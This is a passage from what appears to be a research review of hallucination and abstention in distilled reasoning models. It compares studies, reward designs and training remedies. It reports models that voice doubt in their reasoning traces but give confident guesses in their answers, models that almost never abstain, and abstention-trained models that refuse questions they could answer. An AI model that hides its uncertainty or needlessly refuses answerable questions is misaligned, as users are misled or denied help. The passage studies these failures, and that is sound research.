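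More thinking does not have this effect in every reasoning model. On the unanswerable science questions, OpenAI's o1 abstained 63% of the time when set to low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, its abstention rate changed by no more than three points between settings. Across the whole benchmark, o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%. A model can therefore reason at length and still abstain at a normal rate, at least if it was trained differently from the distilled models. OpenAI has not disclosed most of how it trained o1.

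### Doubt in the trace, certainty in the answer

One of the problems with deleted context is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 meters above the ground. The remaining text omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its trace, s1.1 writes several times that the length is missing and suggests that the user may have forgotten to include it. It tries a length of 5 meters because textbooks often use that number, then $3\sqrt{2}$ meters, then 6 meters. It considers the option $6\sqrt{2}$ meters per second and writes that this would be very fast. It gives $6\sqrt{2}$ as its final answer without mentioning the missing length.

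A second example comes closer to a factual claim. After the deletion, all that remained of a biology question was "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in a cell. The model's trace includes a statement that the question isn't clear. In its final answer, the model picks "ribosome to the proteasome" and explains how a damaged protein meets an enzyme at the ribosome and moves on to be destroyed, as if the question had described this.

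To check how often traces contain doubt that the answers leave out, Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge both. The judge then found more abstentions on unanswerable questions, so such doubt was common. But it also found more abstentions on questions that the models should have answered, especially for s1.1, whose traces are full of "Wait" and self-criticism. Doubt in a trace is therefore only a rough sign that a question is unanswerable, because a student that copies its teacher's way of questioning itself will do so on easy problems too.

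Teacher models also leave their doubt out of their answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, examined widely used reasoning models, including R1, on newly written or collected problems. It describes very definite answers after reasoning that implies clear uncertainty as prevalent. Traces from many leading models also included claims of web searches, though the models had no web access. The team used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for these patterns and warns against reading much into exact rates, since its problem sets were small and the traces varied a great deal between runs. If a teacher model often gives confident answers after hesitant traces, a student model trained on that text can learn to do the same.

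Yao and colleagues report a case from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, the student writes in its trace that it will go with Freddie Keppard but is not entirely confident. Its answer then states flatly that Fred Hager founded the group. The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton led the band, so both names are wrong. The student had probably not stored the fact, and its answer dropped both the name and the doubt in its trace. Answers rarely contradicted the trace in this way. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, only 1.0% of the wrong answers on SimpleQA and 1.7% on TriviaQA did so. These figures exclude answers that kept the name but dropped the doubt.

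The students can still abstain when told to. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's question, telling the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. With this prompt, both the reasoning and the ordinary models abstained more often, but not much more often on answerable questions. Distillation had therefore changed the students' default behavior more than their abilities.

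### Newer pairs of models

The two students in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025. In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from several families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The models included newer ones such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, as well as DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student. Half of the test questions came from *AbstentionBench*, and the other half were school mathematics problems from QuestBench that were unanswerable because a single quantity had been removed.

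Every model's prompt also included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain and stop reasoning if it was. Even so, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. Overall, the instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining, mainly because of the results from four of the six pairs. The paper concludes that reasoning training caused the difference.

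The statistical test behind this conclusion measures the gap between answering and abstaining, which can widen because a model answers better or because it abstains less. Suppose an instruction-tuned model answers 70% of answerable questions correctly and abstains on 75% of unanswerable ones. If reasoning training raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the model goes from being better at abstaining to being better at answering, but it is no more likely to guess. The gap in these models could come partly from better answering, so it doesn't show how much abstention declined.

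Tsvilodub and colleagues' most relevant comparison for distillation is between DeepSeek's student and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but DeepSeek trained the student from the base model. In *AbstentionBench*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions and the base model on 44%. A student that abstained on 50% would look much worse than the Instruct model but slightly better than the base model.

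Tsvilodub and colleagues had another model mark each sentence in the reasoning models' traces that mentioned missing information. The first such sentence usually came within the first quarter of the trace, but the reasoning models continued, and they often answered despite having detected the problem. Their traces for unanswerable questions were at least as long as those for answerable ones. In a small study, 83 people took about equally long on both kinds of question and recognized unanswerable ones better than any of the reasoning models did.

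This suggested a reward that would make stopping worthwhile:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence in which the model notes the missing information. A model that notices the problem in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40 scores 0.625, while one that abstains right after sentence 10 scores 1.

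Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models this way, including DeepSeek's student. Abstention improved in all four, by an average of about 15 or 18 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward for correct answers and correct abstentions also helped. The models could clearly learn to abstain when their reasoning already expressed doubt. However, the training and test questions came from the same two sources, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognize these kinds of problem.

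### Accuracy on facts the model might have stored

Yao and colleagues tested students on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which ask for facts from memory. These questions have answers, so they come closer than unanswerable questions to showing what a student does when it hasn't stored the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each student and its starting model answered correctly.

| Student | TriviaQA, before → after | SimpleQA, before → after |
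|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 63.2 → 47.2 | 7.2 → 3.9 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 64.3 → 58.6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 64.1 → 63.0 | 9.7 → 7.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 74.1 → 75.2 | 21.9 → 16.9 |

On TriviaQA, the losses shrink steadily as the students get larger. The 8-billion-parameter student lost 16 points, a quarter of the questions its starting model had answered correctly, while the 70-billion student gained slightly. SimpleQA doesn't show the same trend. The 70-billion student lost the most points there, 5, because its starting model had the highest score. As a share of what each starting model got right, the 8-billion student lost 46%, the 32-billion and 70-billion students each lost about 23%, and the 14-billion student lost nothing.

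These losses could come from damage to stored facts or from poorer recall. They don't show that the students became more willing to assert answers, because accuracy counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures. The grader that Yao and colleagues used has a separate category for questions a model did not attempt, but they report only the share of correct answers. Two students that differed greatly in how often they abstained could have produced the same TriviaQA result. In this illustration, only the figures for correct answers are real.

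| | Right | Wrong | Gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (8 billion) | 63.2 | 26.8 | 10.0 |
| Student that guesses more | 47.2 | 50.8 | 2.0 |
| Student that guesses no more than before | 47.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 |

The second student is plausible. Yao and colleagues describe reasoning models that repeat the same flawed line of thought, sometimes until they run out of space without giving an answer. They found this in 17.9% of the failed TriviaQA responses from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and in 9.7% of its failed SimpleQA responses. If the 8-billion-parameter student repeated itself in the same share of its failed TriviaQA responses, that would affect about 9 in every 100 questions, more than half the size of its 16-point loss. Some of those responses would still end with an answer, but the others would be neither assertions nor abstentions.

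The prompts also limit what the comparison can show. Yao and colleagues gave the base models three solved examples so that they would respond in the right format, and gave the students the same examples. As in Gekhman's experiments, solved examples encourage a model to answer and leave little room for an increase in how often it does, so even a full count of abstentions might have shown little change. The examples may also have hurt the students, since DeepSeek warns that solved examples lower R1's performance.

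### Calibration and a doubtful probe

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times and treated the share of responses giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. If seven of the ten named the same city, the confidence was 0.7. Calibration error rose from 0.112 to 0.127 for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B.

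The larger increase is probably weak evidence about the effect of training on traces alone. Yao and colleagues class Qwen3-14B as a model trained only by SFT, but Qwen's developers distilled their smaller Qwen3 models in two stages, and the second stage was on-policy. The remaining evidence is an increase of 0.015 in one DeepSeek student. Calibration error also rises whether a model becomes overconfident or underconfident, and a student whose ten responses vary more than before would have lower confidence. The measure doesn't take wording into account, so it cannot show whether the students stated their guesses with less hedging.

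The paper makes the stronger claim that training only by SFT or only by reinforcement learning partly erases a model's internal information about its own uncertainty. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations at the end of a question whether it would answer correctly. In the May 2025 version, however, nine of the ten values in the table of probe results are identical to TriviaQA accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper. For DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student, the table gives a probe accuracy of 63.2% before distillation and 47.2% after, the same as in the accuracy results above.

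At least some of these values can't be the accuracy of a working probe. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the table gives 15.5%, which is also the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered correctly. A probe that predicted "wrong" for every question would be right about 84% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the table contains the wrong column of numbers. Unless a later version corrects it, this experiment doesn't support the claim that distilled students lose internal information about what they know. Kirichenko and colleagues got improvements from a system prompt, and Tsvilodub and colleagues got them from a reward, which suggests that at least some of that information remains when a question is unanswerable.

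Yao and colleagues also argue that forgetting can't fully explain the factual errors, because the models whose parameters changed most were not the ones that lost most accuracy. GLM-Z1-32B was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Its parameters changed more than three times as much from its base model as those of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student did, but its factual accuracy improved. However, the size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the harm depends on how closely new facts resemble old ones, which an average over all parameters does not measure.

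### Higher hallucination rates against other baselines

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested four of DeepSeek's students, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three hallucination benchmarks. Reasoning models hallucinated much more often than their ordinary counterparts on all three. One of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is more useful than plain accuracy because it counts untruthful answers as hallucinations but not admissions of ignorance, so a student would not score worse merely by abstaining more. However, its questions target popular misconceptions, so a wrong answer may reflect a misconception learned in pre-training rather than a guess about a fact the model doesn't know.

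HaluEval, another of the three, is less relevant to the question. The model judges which of two candidate answers is correct, so it does not have to recall the answer unaided and has little reason to abstain.

Li and Ng compared every student with an instruction-tuned model, but DeepSeek had not trained any of these four students from one. The two smallest started from Qwen's specialized mathematics models, which were trained on different text and may have learned fewer general facts. These two students' higher hallucination rates could therefore predate distillation.

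Li and Ng attribute hallucination mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. One of their arguments is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so this training gives it no signal to change. DeepSeek's students were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the argument can apply to them only through R1, which may have learned to guess and passed the habit on to them. The results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because all four students learned from the same teacher.

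### What changes together in these comparisons

None of the four main comparisons has everything that a test of the fourth premise needs.

| Comparison | Uses the student's own starting model | Reports abstentions | Tests recall of real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and Ng | No | Partly, through TruthfulQA | Partly |
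| Tsvilodub and colleagues, DeepSeek's student | No | Yes | Rarely |

The results can't simply be combined because the studies used different prompts, and the same student might abstain often in one study and hardly ever in another. Yao and colleagues showed the models questions with answers, which encourages answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned them about missing information, which encourages abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues did neither by default, but they gave a cue for a final answer only to the reasoning models.

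Training differs in several ways at once as well. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey from October 2026, treat the systems that Yao and colleagues compared as separately trained products whose data, rewards and training methods all vary. They define a stricter test. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in reasoning ability that one specified intervention causes, and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability. The intervention trades one for the other only if

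$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that matter, fixed in advance. Both results must come from matched test questions and hold up statistically, and a training experiment must start from one base model and keep everything else about the training the same. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found none that met this standard. They stress that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

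The comparison between s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B Instruct comes fairly close to testing whether training on reasoning traces teaches a model to assert facts it does not know. s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B Instruct after SFT on 1,000 traces. This training raised its accuracy on answerable questions and made it abstain less often. But most of the questions on which it stopped abstaining were unanswerable for reasons other than the model not knowing a fact, so the result concerns a related kind of reliability. The comparison also lacks a control model trained on 1,000 ordinary answers to the same questions. Without one, the drop in abstention could come from the traces, from every example ending with an answer, or from any further SFT that leaves out examples of abstaining.

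DeepSeek's students have more possible causes to separate. Each was trained from its starting model on 800,000 examples that differ from the earlier data in subject, length and style. Some examples contain facts the student lacks, and the reasoning examples include only responses that reached the right answer. Some of the other models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested also went through reinforcement learning, which can raise or lower abstention depending on the reward. To measure the effect of the unknown facts, researchers would have to train two students from the same model on traces that differ only in whether they contain those facts, then ask both about facts that neither has stored. None of these comparisons does this.

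## Training a student on what it knows

If students assert facts they don't know because their training text contains such facts, fitting the text to what each student knows should reduce unsupported assertions. Researchers have tried this in several ways, but some remedies would help even if the cause were different. The table lists the predictions of four explanations. In imitated guessing, the student copies a teacher that knew the facts, and in inherited guessing, it copies a teacher that was also guessing.

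| Would the remedy reduce false statements? | Imitated guessing | Inherited guessing | Habit of ending with an answer | Damaged memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop text the student does not know | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalize claims that lack support | No | Yes | No | Little |
| Train on the teacher's probabilities | No | Partly | No | Perhaps |
| Teach abstention on unknown questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

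Abstention training should help whichever explanation is correct, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. Filtering is a somewhat better test, but it mainly tests whether the habit of ending with an answer is the only cause.

### Dropping unfamiliar examples

Si, Zhao and colleagues introduced a filter called NOVA in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025). They applied it to Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and to a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4. The students were Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This is ordinary distillation, but the responses are short and contain no reasoning traces.

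For each instruction, the student first writes ten responses of its own. NOVA takes the network's internal vector at the last token of each response and measures how widely the ten vectors spread, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}$$

A student that knows the subject should give similar responses, which makes $F_{\text{ins}}$ low. Another model then groups the ten responses by meaning and finds the group that matches the teacher's answer. If that group contains seven of the ten, the answer's familiarity $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.7. NOVA ranks examples by $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$, averages this rank with a quality rank from a separate reward model, and keeps the top 5%.

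The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter student trained on GPT-4's answers. The first column of results is the share of claims in its biographies that a fact checker supported. MT-Bench measures conversation quality. Nuggets is an alternative filter that keeps examples that help the model with other tasks when shown to it as demonstrations.

| Training data | Supported claims | MT-Bench |
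|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by Nuggets | 47.2% | 66.2 |
| Best 5% by NOVA | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |

Selecting 5% of the data by quality alone added only 1.8 points, so using less data does not explain NOVA's gain of 8.6 points. Familiarity clearly matters, but it may not account for the whole gain, since Nuggets added 5.3 points without measuring it.

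It is less clear that filtering made the student more cautious about making claims. Every model responded to every request for a biography, with or without filtering. The biographies also stayed about the same length, averaging 32.0 facts before filtering and 33.8 after. If those counts include false claims, supported claims rose from about 13 to 17 per biography, while unsupported ones fell only from about 19 to 17. If the student had merely stopped imitating GPT-4's confidence, it should have written less. Instead, it seems to have recalled more of what it knew, as expected if unfamiliar text damages memory or makes facts harder to retrieve.

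Filtering also raised the average score from 38.1 to 45.3 on questions that came with documents containing the answer, where memory should matter little. The gain in biographies was nearly as large at 70 billion parameters, from 53.7% to 60.9%, although a larger student should have had fewer facts to fill in. The biography result is only mild evidence against imitation as the explanation, because GPT-4 may still have known a great deal that the larger student did not.

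NOVA has not helped every model. Xu and colleagues tested it as a comparison for their own method, PRISM. The average score on three factual tests rose slightly for two Qwen3 models but fell from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. They used different training data and a different reward model for quality, so this was not an exact replication of the original experiment.

### Penalizing claims that lack support

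PRISM keeps all the examples and changes the loss on factual words. Xu and colleagues started from real user requests that DeepSeek-V3 had answered. They extracted the factual claims from each answer and gave every sentence a risk between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it was. A sentence that depends on an earlier one inherits the earlier sentence's risk if that is higher. Training then minimizes

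$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\bigl[-\log(1-p_t)\bigr]$$

where $p_t$ is the student's probability for the teacher's word and $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of factual words. The added term grows as the student becomes surer of a risky word, so it pushes that probability down. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the sentence's risk if the word passes two checks, and zero otherwise. The teacher's word must already be the student's first choice, and it must stay first after its probability shrinks in proportion to the risk.

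Suppose the student gives a county 90% and the next candidate 5%. At a risk of 0.5, the county's probability would shrink to 45% and the other's would grow to 27.5%. The penalty applies because the county is still first. At a risk of 0.8, the figures would be 18% and 41%, so the county would no longer be first and the penalty would not apply. For the same reason, the penalty never applies to a claim with a risk of 1, which means the least supported claims are not penalized.

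PRISM's measure of risk describes the text and does not account for what the student knows. "Benedict is in Hubbard County" is true and well supported, so PRISM would train a student on it at full strength even if the student had not stored it. The method should therefore reduce inherited guessing, where the teacher's claims are doubtful, but have little effect on imitated guessing, where the teacher knows the fact and the student does not.

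| Base model | Factual average, SFT → PRISM | General average, SFT → PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 → 74.5 | 75.4 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 → 75.7 | 73.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 72.9 | 47.3 → 48.0 |

The factual gains are small and depend on the weight $\lambda$. For Qwen3 4B, a weight of 0.1 beat ordinary SFT by half a point, but weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did slightly worse than SFT. There are also some losses that the general averages don't show. Llama 3.1 dropped from 50.7 to 47.7 on MMLU and from 45.8 to 43.1 on following instructions, while its coding score rose by seven points.

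These results barely help distinguish between the explanations because the tests hardly involve memory. Two of the three factual tests give the model five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether a response agrees with a supplied text. A student could improve on all three and still name a county every time it is asked about a town it doesn't know.

### Softening the targets

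A written answer names one county even if the teacher was torn between two. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that such hard targets make students overconfident, and they add the teacher's next-token probabilities to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

The second term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The researchers first fine-tuned each teacher on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, and then trained a smaller model of the same family on the same set. The teacher and student had 13 and 7 billion parameters for Llama 2, 70 and 8 billion for Llama 3.1, and 32 and 7 billion for Qwen2.5.

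The gains over ordinary SFT were modest. With the largest weight on the teacher, the share of one-sentence news summaries that agreed with their article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5. A second measure of made-up content got slightly worse for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 lost about a point on two tests of general reasoning, and Llama 2 gained three points on another.

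Summaries test faithfulness to a source, so the experiment leaves open what happens to facts from memory. The mathematics suggests that soft targets would not help much with imitated guessing. If the written answer names a county to which the teacher gives probability $q$, the student's best probability for that county is

$$p = \frac{1 + \alpha q}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a teacher that gives the answer 60% probability lowers the target from 100% to 80%, while one that gives it 99% lowers the target only to 99.5%. Soft targets therefore pass on the teacher's uncertainty, but the teacher has almost none about a fact it knows, even when the student doesn't know it.

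### From "I am unsure" to "I don't know"

Teaching a student to abstain requires examples that match its own gaps in knowledge. *R-Tuning* was an early method for producing them. The model answers each training question once, and the developers then add "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training data if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Because the correct answer stays in the data either way, the standard version trains the model on facts it lacks, and the model still states an answer before it expresses doubt.

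The benefit varied between models. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence and scored how well this put correct answers ahead of wrong ones. On kinds of fact missing from the training data, LLaMA-13B scored higher than it did after ordinary fine-tuning (77.3 versus 64.1), but LLaMA-7B scored lower (74.6 versus 78.1). A variant that chose the labels without using correct answers generally did better than the original. It asked each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. Later work often replaces the answer itself with "I don't know", as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does. The relabeling experiments with PaLM 2-S and Llama 2 7B used the same idea.

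### Teaching DeepSeek's students to abstain

In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied abstention training to reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 8-billion-parameter Llama student. They first read 50 wrong answers each from these two students and Qwen3-8B, and sorted the errors by hand.

| Failure pattern | Llama student | Qwen student | Qwen3-8B |
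|---|---|---|---|
| Last-minute guessing | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| Second-thought spiraling | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Checking a false assumption and accepting it | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Drifting to a different question | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In last-minute guessing, the model reasons at length without reaching a conclusion and then gives an answer anyway. Asked the color of the liqueur Parfait d'Amour, the Llama student wrote that it was not fully sure and then answered "golden", even though its prompt included examples of refusing. In second-thought spiraling, the model considers the right answer but then rejects it. Asked who composed *Turandot*, the same student considered Puccini, rejected him, and chose Prokofiev.

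Last-minute guessing accounts for about half of the 150 errors and seems to come from the habit of always ending with an answer. Spiraling accounts for a third, and a missing fact cannot explain those errors because the model had already produced the correct answer. The counts are rough because Yang and colleagues were looking for these two patterns when they sorted the errors.

BARREL trains a model in three steps. It first samples answers to each training question under several prompts, as SliCK does, and labels a question known if at least one answer is right. GPT-4 then writes a reasoning trace for each question. For a known question, the trace gives the right answer with evidence, goes through alternatives and returns to the answer. For an unknown one, it goes through several candidates without enough evidence for any of them and ends with "Sorry, I don't know". After SFT on these traces,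 BARREL trains the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 for a refusal.

The next table shows the Llama student's results on 3,000 test questions from three factual benchmarks, as percentages of questions. Each row starts from the student that DeepSeek released.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 71.7 | 0.2 |
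| R1's traces, known questions only | 38.4 | 60.7 | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for refusing | 47.2 | 52.5 | 0.3 |
| BARREL, SFT only | 31.9 | 50.2 | 17.9 |
| BARREL, both stages | 40.7 | 29.6 | 29.7 |

The experiment in the second row comes closest to the remedy that the imitation argument suggests. Yang and colleagues removed every question that the student could not answer and trained it on R1's correct traces for the rest. Accuracy rose by ten points, but the student still almost never abstained. Removing unknown questions is therefore not enough to undo the student's readiness to answer. The result does not show what caused that readiness, because DeepSeek had already trained the student on 800,000 examples, and it rarely abstained even before this experiment. A trace for a question the student can answer may also mention other facts it does not know.

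### When refusing earns nothing

A separate comparison on the Llama student shows how strongly the reward controls abstention. Yang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from either DeepSeek's student or the same student after BARREL's SFT stage. They trained each with and without a reward that scored refusals higher than wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each model abstained on after training.

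| Starting point | Refusal scores the same as an error | Refusal scores −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| After BARREL's SFT | 0.9 | 29.7 |

The bottom left cell is the most informative. SFT had taught this model to abstain on 17.9% of questions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers almost eliminated those abstentions. No better-informed teacher wrote the training text at this stage, so a reward that treats refusals as errors can make a model answer almost every question even when it has no teacher to imitate. R1 was also trained with such rewards, which makes it more plausible that its students inherited the habit of almost always answering.

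The difference comes from how refusals are scored. When a refusal scores −0.5, guessing scores higher on average only if the model is more than 25% sure, but when a refusal scores −1, the same as an error, guessing is better however unsure the model is.

The top right cell supports Schulman's and Goldberg's advice to begin with supervised examples of abstaining. A model that has learned to abstain also does so on new questions. The BARREL models refused to answer most of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, of which the original students could answer only about 3%. They also refused more than 96% of a set of unanswerable questions unlike any in their training.

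### When the student writes its own text

On-policy distillation seems like a natural remedy because the student learns from its own sentences instead of the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, warns that students trained on fixed teacher text may copy the teacher's "style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy", citing the 2023 study of models that imitated ChatGPT. The post's main experiments are on mathematics and do not test whether on-policy distillation avoids this flaw.

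In the company's version, the student writes a response and the teacher computes how probable it finds each token. The token's reward is

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so a token loses reward if the student likes it much more than the teacher does. In one example, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and forgets that they melt. The teacher penalizes the words that begin the wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, which follows from what came before. This has an advantage for factual guesses. A county that the student makes up early in a trace draws a penalty where it first appears, and the student gets practice at continuing from text that contains its own mistakes.

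But the teacher still scores the student's answers using its own knowledge. Suppose the student can only narrow the location of Benedict and similar towns to 20 equally likely counties. For each town, the teacher assigns 99.7% probability to the right county, 0.01% to each wrong county, and 0.1% to "I don't know". If the whole answer counted as a single choice, the best student under reverse KL would abstain 24% of the time, because the teacher gives each wrong county a lower probability than "I don't know". The best student under forward KL would abstain 0.1% of the time, like the teacher. On-policy distillation could then teach the student to abstain far more often than the teacher does.

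That benefit depends on how the training assigns credit. Thinking Machines scores each token separately, without passing later penalties back to earlier tokens. An answer that begins "Benedict is in" therefore scores well up to that point, since a teacher that knows the answer would begin the same way. The penalty falls on the county, when the student has already begun a sentence that must name one. The student again begins an assertion 99.9% of the time and learns only to distribute its guesses differently among the counties. The company tried passing penalties back and saw no improvement in performance, but it does not report how often the student abstained.

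The student could also avoid the problem by learning where Benedict is. But Tang and Yang's lookup tables suggest that on-policy distillation with reverse KL teaches new facts poorly, so the gap in knowledge would mostly remain.

Some evidence suggests that a teacher's manner also passes to the student in on-policy training. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning without any task reward, while its performance held steady. In on-policy self-distillation, students learned to state the high confidence of a teacher that had seen the solution, and developers had to replace that confidence figure with the student's own success rate. Qwen3-8B, whose training included an on-policy stage, answered 99.6% of the questions in the BARREL tests and got 57.6% of them wrong. It had trained on fixed traces first, so on-policy distillation may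 not have caused its habit of answering when it does not know, but evidently did not remove it.

Developers usually combine the two stages. Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 fixed examples from OpenThoughts3, bringing it to 60% on AIME 2024, and then raised its score to 70% with on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned this way from more than ten specialized teachers. The method is spreading because it takes little compute and works well for reasoning. If it fails to remove a student's tendency to assert facts it does not know, more models will have that tendency.

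*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does without a better-informed teacher. The model writes ten reasoned responses to each of 3,000 factual requests, and an automatic checker that searches the web picks the one with the largest share of true claims. The model trains on the chosen responses, then continues with reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance. Across six benchmarks, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and responses contained 23% more facts. Because the reward targets false claims directly, we would expect this improvement under any explanation of the problem.

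A better test of these accounts is the same paper's comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3, in which R1's rate of false claims was on average 10 points higher. R1 was trained from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, mainly through reinforcement learning and on text from its own earlier versions, so no larger teacher supplied facts it lacked. Evidently, reasoning training can make a model less factual even without the gap in knowledge between teacher and student that the imitation argument requires. The gap may still have an additional effect in distilled students.

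### What filtering and abstention cost

Filtering may remove the examples that teach reasoning. In the NOVA experiments, selecting by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but cut the MT-Bench score from 64.3 to 48.6, and Si and colleagues added the quality score to prevent this. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, NOVA lowered the school mathematics score from 85.1 to 81.6 for Qwen3 4B but raised it from 88.0 to 90.8 for Qwen3 8B and from 51.9 to 58.8 for Llama 3.1.

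None of these experiments used long reasoning traces, where the danger should be greater. A student gives scattered answers both when it lacks a fact and when it cannot yet solve a problem, so a filter like NOVA would discard hard math problems along with obscure geography questions. It would also leave fewer traces to train on. Thinking Machines estimates that going from 400,000 to 2 million traces would raise the AIME score by ten points. On the same logarithmic trend, keeping only a quarter of the 400,000 would lower it by about nine points. Removing individual claims from traces, as Becker and colleagues did with conversations, would avoid most of this loss.

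Abstention training carries the opposite risk, that the model refuses questions it can answer. BARREL's SFT stage on GPT-4's traces had this effect on the Llama student, which answered "I don't know" to the question about *Turandot* but correctly named Puccini after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues varied the mix of known and unknown questions and found that a larger share of known ones raised accuracy but brought back false answers. The sum of right answers and mistaken refusals stayed nearly constant, so changing the mix only changed how readily the model refused.

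Reinforcement learning reduced the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. Compared with training that gave no credit for refusing, the full method led the Llama student to give 6.5 fewer right answers and 22.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If the comparison model had refused equally often but at random, it would have lost about 14 right answers. The other two models lost almost no right answers.

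| Model | Right, no credit for refusing → BARREL | Wrong, no credit for refusing → BARREL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama student, 8 billion | 47.2 → 40.7 | 52.5 → 29.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 28.7 → 28.3 | 71.3 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.6 → 50.5 | 49.2 → 19.6 |

These counts are more useful than the paper's headline result, a rise in "reliability" from 39.3% to about 61.5% for the Llama student. The 39.3% is the student's score after further training on R1's traces; as released, it scored 28.3%. The measure also simplifies to accuracy plus $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of questions refused. The second term rises as the model refuses more questions, up to half of them, whether or not it knew the answers. Refusing at random at BARREL's rate would have raised the comparison model's reliability from 47.5% to 54%.

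The students kept their reasoning ability. On MATH500, the Llama student's score went from 81.8% to 81.0% and the Qwen student's from 85.6% to 86.8%, though Yang and colleagues included some mathematics in the Llama student's training. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had noticed missing information, which shortened traces by 44% on average while the models kept their ability to answer answerable questions.

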